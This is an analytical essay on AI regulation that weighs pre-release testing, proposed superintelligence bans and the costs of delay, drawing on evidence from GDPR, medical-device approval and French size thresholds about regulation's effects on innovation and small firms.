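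A tax also requires the government to know the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that taxes fall short when developers disagree about how dangerous an algorithm is and the regulator can't observe their expectations. The researchers recommend that the regulator decide whether an algorithm can be released immediately or needs a controlled trial first, and use any trial results to approve or withdraw it.

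### Amodei's proposal of June 2026

Amodei proposed a system of testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously favoured disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and badly aimed rules would waste effort. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure by finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework released with the essay:

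1. The rules would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.
2. The developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It would publish the results and a safety framework.
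3. An independent evaluator, with access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, would publish its own assessment.
4. A government agency could act if the developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the company, block further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

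The fourth step could change what developers build more than any of the others, because a dangerous model could stay on sale if it had good safeguards but might not without them. Developers would then have a commercial reason to pay for safeguards. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, did not let its evaluator block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

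Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for a regulator. The comparison fits his essay better than Anthropic's framework. A new aircraft design needs a certificate before it can carry airline passengers, whereas several of the framework's options would let a company release a model and have the agency intervene afterwards. That would cause less delay than pre-deployment approval, but it would offer little protection against a model that did serious harm in its first week or that thieves had already copied. Amodei also says that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

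He wants the opposite for medicines that AI helps to discover. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process in America and Europe, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates than regulators can handle. He asks regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI toxicity predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated control groups in place of some human volunteers. He also proposes faster approval for drugs that work unusually well.

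These proposals amount to differential technology development, with more checks on general-purpose models and fewer delays for one of their most valuable uses. The proposals can conflict, because a model that is good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens. If the agency blocked such a model, drug researchers would lose it too. Amodei's approach would work best if developers could give laboratories access to abilities withheld from the public.

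### Prohibiting superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (*Persuasion*, 2026) that testing is inadequate because nobody would be able to control a superintelligence that failed the test. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data without understanding most of what happens inside them, Miotti writes, and the systems' abilities are improving much faster than methods of control. Even if one company found a way to control its systems, a competitor could build a dangerous one first. Miotti concludes that governments must stop everyone from building superintelligence.

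Miotti argues that a ban on superintelligence is enforceable because a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces, and most of the leading designs come from Nvidia. Large data centres use as much electricity as small cities and are visible from satellites. Countries in the treaty would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls or sanctions against anyone else who tried to build it. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make such monitoring impossible within a few years.

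Miotti cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. No country has used them in war since 1945, but nine countries now have them. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent even one system from being built, since Miotti believes that just one could wipe out humanity.

Human cloning looks like a closer precedent, because scientists have largely stayed away from it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, called for a six-month halt to training more powerful models and put human cloning first in a list of technologies that society had already paused. The comparison appeals to advocates of prohibition because the law stopped biologists from cloning people but let them go on cloning animals and cells. By analogy, AI developers could keep working on medical tools and translation while the law stopped them from building superintelligence.

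Sandberg argues, less encouragingly, that the restrictions on cloning succeeded because very few people wanted to clone a human being. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when demand is low, and when one authority can make and enforce the decision. Frontier AI currently meets the first condition but clearly fails the second, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Control over chips gives a few governments some of the power the third requires, but they would have to agree to use it.

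Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). It would also pause all advanced AI development, not just work on superintelligence, until a new federal regulator had written safety rules.

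### The difficulty of defining superintelligence

Miotti's essay describes superintelligence as vastly more capable than humans, but *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar. According to its official summary, the bill would prohibit any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. On the day the bill was announced, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. So a product already on sale could arguably have met the bill's definition.

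Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, found another problem in the bill's text. The bill also bans any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models could already automate such research. If so, the bill would make it illegal to develop, fund or even possess today's leading models. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

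If Sanders and Casar want to stop today's leading models too, they are proposing to ban frontier AI as it exists, and they can't also promise that most AI development would go on as before. Many laws use broad terms that courts and agencies make more precise over time, but this is much less tolerable when engineers could go to prison than when the penalty is a fine.

A limit on computing power would be clearer. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of any AI system that used more than an agreed amount. Developers would know before they started whether a project was legal, and inspectors would have something to measure. However, the cap would block a large medical model as well as a dangerous agent, and governments would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to do more with less computing power. Inspectors would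 still face hard cases. Scher (2025), who also wants a treaty, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Nobody has yet shown how to write a rule that is clear and also singles out superintelligence.

### Whether public rules spread control

Supporters of both steering and prohibition argue that a few companies already control AI. These companies decide which abilities to develop and when to release them, while the people who stand to lose their jobs or safety have no vote. In March 2026, announcing a bill to pause the building of AI data centres, Sanders said the country could not leave decisions that would reshape its economy and democracy to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).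 On this view, even a rule that left fewer companies in the market could spread power, because elected officials and courts would share in the decisions.

If a company needs an agency's permission to release an AI product, two organisations have to agree instead of one. The public gains a way to stop the product but still can't make the company build a different one. The agency can also block releases by every developer, a power no company has. A president who controlled the agency could punish a company for criticising the government or favour one that supplied the army.

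Amodei shares this concern and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of powerful AI. Anthropic's framework suggests several limits on the agency. The agency might have to go to court before acting, except for temporary emergency measures. It could respond only to the listed violations, not to its own opinion of a model's risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action have access to AI as capable as what the government is using against them. Otherwise officials could deny a powerful model to the public and then keep it for themselves.

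How much an approval law would add to the state's power depends on what it replaces. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, without needing a law written for AI. A statute with published tests and a right of appeal would restrain a government that already acts this way, but it would give a large new power to one that had left developers alone.

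A prohibition would leave officials less discretion only if its terms were clear. Under the Sanders bill, prosecutors and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to decide which systems "could lead to" superintelligence, and almost every frontier developer would depend on their decisions. A cap on computing power would give them less to decide, if it also applied to the government's own laboratories.

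## The case that rules delay benefits without changing the outcome

Critics who oppose both steering and prohibition often make two claims together. The first is that slowing AI down leads to deaths and lost wealth, because people go without the medicines and cheaper goods it would have produced. The second is that a valuable technology arrives whatever any government does. These claims need different evidence and are hard to reconcile.

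### The two errors an approver can make

A regulator that approves products for sale can approve a harmful one or hold back a beneficial one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, from a website run by the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok, explains why the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worries more about approving a harmful drug than about delaying a good one. If an approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents and Congress holds hearings. If a child dies while a good drug awaits approval, the parents and even the doctor may never learn that the drug could have helped. Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that these patients lie in "an invisible graveyard".

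In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team at the FDA was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, so the supervisor's caution caused little delay.

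Klein and Tabarrok add that approving a bad drug is a mistake that tends to get corrected, because injured patients complain and doctors stop prescribing it. Patients rarely complain about a good drug they never received, though people with AIDS organised and pressured the FDA.

This doesn't mean regulators are always too cautious. Tabarrok praises an analysis by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept to serve patients best. They found the FDA's usual standard much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but slightly too lax for less deadly cancers.

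The argument applies well to an AI tool that reads X-rays, because a hospital can stop using a bad one. It applies less well to the dangers that worry supporters of frontier AI rules. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a pandemic, so the mistake of approving a dangerous model may be impossible to correct. The lost benefits of withholding a model are also more likely to be noticed, because frontier developers are rich and can complain directly to the president.

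### What a delay costs

Suppose an AI model would help doctors save 200,000 lives a year. A government review would delay its release by six months, which would cost 100,000 lives. The review would also cut the chance that someone uses the model to start a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the pandemic would kill 20 million people, that cut saves 160,000 lives on average, so the review saves 60,000 more lives than it costs. In general, a delay is worthwhile when

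pL > BT

B is the benefit lost per year of delay, T is the delay in years, L is the size of the irreversible harm, and p is how much the delay reduces the harm's probability. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| | Lives lost to delay | Lives saved on average | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100,000 | 160,000 | +60,000 |
| Review takes a year | 200,000 | 160,000 | −40,000 |
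| Model would save 400,000 lives a year | 200,000 | 160,000 | −40,000 |
| Review cuts the risk by only 0.4 points | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20,000 |

Critics and defenders can accept this arithmetic and still disagree, because nobody has good data on p. Critics also tend to overstate B. If doctors can keep using last year's model during the review, the only benefit delayed is the new model's improvement over it.

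In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what delay would mean if a superintelligence could cure ageing. About 170,000 people die every day. The average person now has about 40 years left, but would have about 1,400 more years if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. So if launching a superintelligence had a probability x of killing everyone at once, it would still raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below 97 per cent.

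That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The calculation also assumes the only choices are to launch now or never, but a regulator can wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous.

Bostrom therefore also models how long to wait. In a simplified version of his model, someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any one year, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of surviving the launch by more than about 2.5 per cent of its current value. If a launch today had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a year's wait would have to reduce that risk to below about 18 per cent.

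- If safety research halves the risk every year, the chance of survival rises from 80 per cent to 90, 95, 97.5 and then 98.75. The fourth year adds too little, so the best wait is three years.
- If research removes 90 per cent of the risk every year, the chance rises from 80 per cent to 98 in the first year, and there is little left to gain after that. The best wait is one year.
- If research removes only 5 per cent of the risk every year, a year's wait raises the chance from 80 per cent to 81. It is better to launch immediately.

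In Bostrom's full model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research progresses slowly. He often favours building the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. This gives some support to testing before release but very little to a long moratorium.

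The model counts only people alive today. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a full judgement must include other important factors. He argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely and future generations count too. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as mostly favouring rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

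### The argument that technology is inevitable

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Once the necessary parts exist, they argue, someone soon combines them, and often several people do. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet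 engine in 1937. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern, since the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

They add that societies with no contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, arrived at many of the same inventions. Finally, they argue that competition will lead companies to build machines that need no human worker, because these can do far more than tools that help one, and that a country that refuses to use them will fall behind. If so, the maintenance tools that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want for aircraft mechanics would only postpone the mechanics' replacement.

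Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had never lived, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But no government tried to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case provides little evidence about what happens when one does. The sample is also biased, because a technology that everybody abandoned leaves no rival patents to count. And isolated societies did not converge on everything. Mesoamerican potters put wheels on small figurines, but there is no evidence that anyone there built a cart.

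Barnett and colleagues discuss apparent counterexamples such as nuclear power, which they think regulation held back only because coal, gas and other sources could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to control them. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They also cite failed restrictions, including Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

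These explanations limit the theory to technologies that offer a quick, overwhelming advantage and have no good substitute. Frontier AI may well be one, but then the argument depends more on a forecast about AI than on the history of aluminium and telephones. Nuclear weapons also only partly support the theory. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and more than 60 years later nine do. Governments didn't prevent the technology, but treaties and pressure probably helped to limit who has it.

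Yann LeCun has compared a treaty on superintelligence to banning jet engines in 1920, when nobody had built one. He means that superintelligence is too distant for anyone to write sensible rules about it, whereas Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think the technology will follow soon after its parts are ready. For its first 17 years, a 1920 ban would have had no actual jet engine to delay, though it might have discouraged useful research. The comparison has become harder to defend since models as capable as GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

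### Why the two claims conflict

Barnett and colleagues argue that governments can affect when full automation arrives but not whether it does. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable", and argue that delay would be a mistake because full automation would bring cures and great wealth. These claims are consistent because a rule can delay medical progress without changing the eventual outcome.

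A delay is much of what supporters of a slowdown want. Amodei asked for an extra year or two for safety research, not for a world without powerful AI. If the research works, people get the same technology later with a smaller chance of catastrophe, so a delay could change the outcome even if superintelligence is inevitable.

Other critics say that one country's rule would not even delay the technology, because a foreign developer would release it just as soon. The country would then lose profits and perhaps military power, but patients would get new medicines on the same date unless their government kept the foreign product out. Anyone who believes that China would overtake a regulated United States therefore can't also blame American rules for deaths worldwide from delay.

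### The Porter hypothesis

Some defenders of regulation deny that good rules slow innovation. Many of them rely on Michael Porter, a Harvard economist who argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules often make companies more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates this idea into three versions. The weak version holds that well-designed rules cause companies to innovate. The narrow version holds that flexible rules, such as a tax on pollution, do this better than rules that prescribe a technology. The strong version holds that the innovations often save companies more than the rules cost them.

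Economists objected that a company would not need a law to make it do something profitable. Porter replied that companies often miss opportunities. Managers put off investments that cost money now and pay off later. A company may also avoid research that its competitors would copy. In that case, a rule that makes them all invest can leave them all better off.

The evidence for the weak version is fairly good. Ambec and colleagues report that when American companies' pollution-control costs rose 1 per cent, their research spending rose 0.15 per cent, although their total patents did not clearly change. Several other studies found more patents for environmental technology. But innovation in one area can come at the expense of another. Stricter rules led American paper mills, for example, to shift investment from productivity to pollution control.

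The strong version has much less support. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how environmental rules affected productivity or competitiveness. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect, so the typical rule neither made companies richer nor did the measurable damage that critics predict. Positive effects were more likely for whole countries or regions than for individual companies.

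Researchers disagree about whether flexible rules are better for innovation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which combined 58 papers, found that flexible rules encouraged environmental innovation. But Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, describes studies in which prescriptive rules were associated with more green patents and market-based ones were not.

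The weak version suggests that safety rules would lead AI companies to invent better safeguards, which is what supporters of steering want. The strong version is harder to apply to AI. Pollution is often wasted fuel or chemicals, so a factory that pollutes less may save money, but an AI model's ability to find flaws in software is dangerous and valuable for the same reason. The hypothesis also doesn't support a moratorium, which leaves a company with no permitted way to make the product.

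### Bradford on Europe's technology gap

Critics of regulation often point to Europe, which has strict digital rules and few large technology companies. European firms account for less than 4 per cent of the value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and American firms for 73 per cent. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the rules are not the main cause. Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, blames four other things:

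- Europe's digital market is still divided between countries, which makes it hard for a company to grow.
- Its capital markets supply less money to young companies.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, so people take fewer risks.
- Its immigration policies do too little to attract foreign talent.

The timing of the General Data Protection Regulation supports Bradford's case. The EU privacy law, which critics mention most, took effect in 2018, long after Google and Facebook had become dominant. But Europe already had a privacy directive in 1995, and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky has argued that if the whole world had followed it, there might have been no Facebook or Gmail.

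Bradford shows convincingly that the gap is poor evidence against regulation, because Europe and America differ in so many other ways. But even if all four causes are real, the rules could still have made matters worse. Bradford acknowledges that the privacy law was costly for small companies and that there is little research on technology rules. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, finds in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) that strict rules helped European companies in chemicals and green technology but often failed to produce competitive ones in digital markets.

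### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, goes further than Bradford and argues against the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. That belief holds only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and getting ahead makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three premises and writes that the promise of faster innovation through deregulation is often the opposite of the truth.

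The evidence on speed is weaker than that. Abiri says that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules "consistently drive innovation", but the footnote cites Cohen and Tubb, who covered 103 publications and mostly found no significant effect. The figure of 58 matches *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which measured only green innovation. Abiri also presents a survey of investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. IBM reports that new data standards cut the time to clear data by about 60 per cent, but this is the company's account of its own programme.

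Abiri's better examples compare one kind of regulation with another. Britain's financial regulator lets selected start-ups test products under supervision, which cut authorisation time by 40 per cent compared with its normal process. The FDA now reviews drugs much faster than it did before 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for reviewers. These examples show that governments can speed up approval, but not that products arrive as quickly as they would if no approval were required. One of Abiri's own cases suggests otherwise, since a compulsory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Later Chinese models reportedly passed within weeks, once developers knew what paperwork to submit.

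Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the financial crisis, added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks bore a disproportionate share of them. Abiri's more defensible conclusion is that how a rule is designed matters more than whether a rule exists.

Predictability is one part of a rule's design. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* finds some evidence that rules slow innovation but stronger evidence that uncertainty about them does. American developers faced considerable uncertainty during the federal restrictions of June 2026. A law with fixed deadlines might reduce the delay they already face.

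## Whether compliance costs favour large firms: privacy law, medical devices and size thresholds

In the free-entry model, a fixed compliance cost reduces the number of small firms and barely affects large ones. Economists have measured the effects of a European privacy law, American medical device rules and French labour law. Small firms usually did fare worse than large ones, but often not mainly because of paperwork costs. In France, the small firms not covered by the rules may have benefited.

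### Website vendors under the European privacy law

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The regulation covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is. Personal data includes the identifiers in cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser. A firm needs a legal basis for using personal data, which for advertising is usually the person's consent. It must collect no more data than it needs, report breaches, and let people see, correct or erase their data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

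*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal overview, argues that the regulation favours companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that don't. A search engine can ask its own users for consent, but an advertising network depends on other companies' websites to ask for it.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other tools. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites through a French internet connection, once just before enforcement began and 13 times over the following six months. The average site used 14.5 vendors before enforcement and 12.4 a week after it began, a fall of about 15 per cent. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. Among sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped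 one, 98.9 per cent kept Google's. Google's share of links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent.

The table gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for all vendors and for the four largest categories.

| | Before | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
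| Visitor statistics | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

Google and Facebook account for all of the initial rise. Among the other vendors, the index fell from 46 to 43. Yet both companies lost customers. Facebook's tools were on 49.8 per cent of sites before the deadline and 45.0 per cent a week later, but its market share rose slightly because smaller vendors lost more.

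The vendors' own compliance costs don't explain this well, because the websites chose which vendors to drop. A site that shares visitors' data with a vendor takes on some legal risk, and it may see a famous company as the safer partner. Market concentration rose by the same 25 points among sites that used consent software and sites that didn't, although some economists had expected consent pop-ups to favour familiar names. Something similar could happen with AI if banks and hospitals that fear liability buy only from developers with large legal departments, even when a smaller developer complies just as well.

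The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because a law that protects EU residents everywhere leaves few websites unaffected. A before-and-after comparison is convincing for the first week, since three-quarters of the fall came within about two days of the deadline, but much less convincing for the rest of the year. By December the average site used as many vendors as before, and among the four largest categories only advertising was still more concentrated, by about 6 per cent. Website owners may have relaxed their compliance when regulators issued no fines, or the number of vendors per site, which had been growing for years, may have kept growing and hidden a lasting effect of the law.

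A later study supports the second explanation. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 publishers, some subject to the law and some not, over 32 months. Both groups added trackers, the software that records what people do online, but those subject to the law ended up with about four fewer per publisher than they would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.8 per cent. The true reduction may be larger, because *European privacy law and global markets for data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, found that sites with audiences outside the EU also cut their links to vendors, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. It also found that Google gained market share while most other vendors lost it, so the evidence for increased market concentration is not limited to a single week in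 May 2018.

Small websites also lost a larger share of their audience than large ones. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, followed 6,387 sites for 19 months after enforcement began. They estimated how much traffic the affected sites would have had without the law, using visits by non-EU users to non-EU sites. After 18 months, the smallest tenth of sites had lost 21.5 per cent of their weekly visits and the largest tenth 9.0 per cent, so a small site's traffic fell about 14 per cent relative to a large one's. About a quarter of all sites gained visits.

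The average loss was 4.9 per cent after three months and 10.0 per cent after 18, and it kept growing while regulators took their first enforcement actions. However, the sample covers only the most popular sites in 13 countries, so even its smallest sites are fairly large.

### Lost apps and start-ups

Losing small firms does more harm if they would have made something people wanted. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

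The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 per cent of use, so few people can have missed them. The apps that developers never launched are a bigger loss, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. Before the law, about 20,000 of every 100,000 new apps reached 10,000 installations within a year. Afterwards, developers launched about 53,000 apps for every 100,000 before, and only about 11,000 of those reached that mark. If developers had given up only on apps that would have failed, about 20,000 would still have succeeded.

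Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32 per cent of the benefit they get from apps. They assume that GDPR caused the entire fall in launches and that the missing apps would have been as good as the rest, and they leave out most of the value of privacy. New apps became somewhat less intrusive. The share that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, though it had already been declining.

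Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group and could not find one. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38 and 50 per cent of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. They conclude that the law affected developers everywhere. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, instead attribute the disappearances to Google's removal of low-quality apps from its store at the time. Apple's App Store had to follow the same law and had no comparable drop.

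This is a serious objection to blaming GDPR for the apps that disappeared, but a weaker one to blaming it for the fall in new apps, because launches roughly halved on Apple's store too. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business, and its results suggest a real effect that was probably smaller than the headline figures.

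Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares European technology ventures with American ones, using deals from 2014 to 2019. The two groups had followed similar trends before the EU adopted the law. After it took effect, European ventures closed 26.1 per cent fewer deals a month relative to American ones. The gap was widest in the first six months, though part of it lasted into 2019. First-round deals, which fund new companies, fell by 17.8 per cent.

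*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same three economists and a fourth, narrows the finding. Deals in the EU led by American investors fell by 20.6 per cent. Deals by EU investors fell by 13.0 per cent, but this fall was not statistically significant, so the true effect could have been zero. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor. Both changes suggest that American investors were worried about a law they didn't understand well, and that some responded by investing with European partners who understood it better.

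The drop was largest for new ventures and for those that depend on data, which are most likely to compete with Google and Facebook. But neither paper measures whether the missing deals would have produced successful companies. The estimate is also too high if investors moved money from Europe to the United States, because that would have raised the American figures. Two of the economists acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a policy group.

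### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need approval based on clinical evidence. Most Class II devices need only a review showing that they are similar to a device already on sale, and most Class I devices can be sold without either.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk device of each kind with those that followed. The first spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in approval, which implies a wait of about 28 months instead of 21. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for the company that applied first. Stern roughly estimates that the delay adds at least 7 per cent to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

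An established manufacturer can fund those months from sales of its other products, while a start-up with one device has to keep paying its staff with investors' money. Stern finds that small firms are less likely to introduce the first device of a kind. This fits the theory that approval favours large firms but doesn't prove it, because small firms might lack the money to go first even without a regulator.

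Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they were shorter when the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted. The first applicant apparently waits longer because the agency is still working out its requirements, and later applicants benefit from that work. An agency could therefore help small firms by publishing its requirements early, without lowering its safety standards.

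*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of medical device that the FDA moved to lighter regulation with types that it didn't. The types that moved saw more new technologies, and better ones. The increase was greatest among small firms and firms with little experience of regulation. More companies entered the market, and medical procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Of these studies, this one most directly supports the claim that approval requirements protect incumbents, because Rogers observed newcomers entering when the requirements were relaxed.

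According to a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, based on an earlier draft, safety can also improve after deregulation, possibly because manufacturers have more to fear from lawsuits when they can no longer point to a strict FDA review. The brief puts the benefits Americans forgo at up to $55 billion a year if all 2,500 types of Class II device responded in the same way.

That condition is doubtful, because the FDA didn't choose which devices to deregulate at random. Rogers studied established types, and the agency is unlikely to relax its rules for a type it considers dangerous. The findings are good evidence for lightening regulation once a product is familiar, but a poor guide to the first device of its kind, whose risks nobody has had time to observe.

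### French firms and the fiftieth employee

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. These firms have had to set up a works council, for example, and prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. In most economies the number of firms declines smoothly as size increases, but France has unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching.

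Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the number of firms bunched just below the size threshold to infer how much firms will give up to avoid the rules. Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

This cost matters at the threshold because it applies to the whole payroll at once. If each worker costs €40,000 a year, a firm with 49 workers pays €1.96 million. Hiring one more raises its wage bill to €2 million and adds €46,000 because of the rules, so the fiftieth worker costs €86,000. The fifty-first costs only about €41,000. A firm that would otherwise have 52 workers does better to stop at 49, while one with enough business for 200 will accept the cost and keep growing.

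Garicano and colleagues compare the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth one their model predicts, rather than with a separate comparison group, so their results depend on the model. The results also depend on honest reporting, since a firm that claims 49 workers may employ a few more or may have split itself in two.

In an earlier version of their work, Garicano and colleagues found that small firms were the main winners, contrary to what critics of regulation might expect. Workers lost most, and large firms lost somewhat less. Rules that discourage large firms from hiring can lower wages, which makes workers cheaper for exempt firms. An exemption can therefore reduce market concentration but still make a country poorer, because it leaves too many small firms. The cost to the economy was less than 1 per cent of GDP if wages adjusted freely and more than 5 per cent if they couldn't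 fall.

A size threshold can also discourage innovation. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) compared firms just below the threshold with smaller and larger ones. Its data covered more than 150,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank. The share of firms that innovate, measured by patents, drops sharply just below 50 employees. Firms usually innovate more when demand for their products grows, but those just below the threshold, which would come under the rules if they grew, respond much less.

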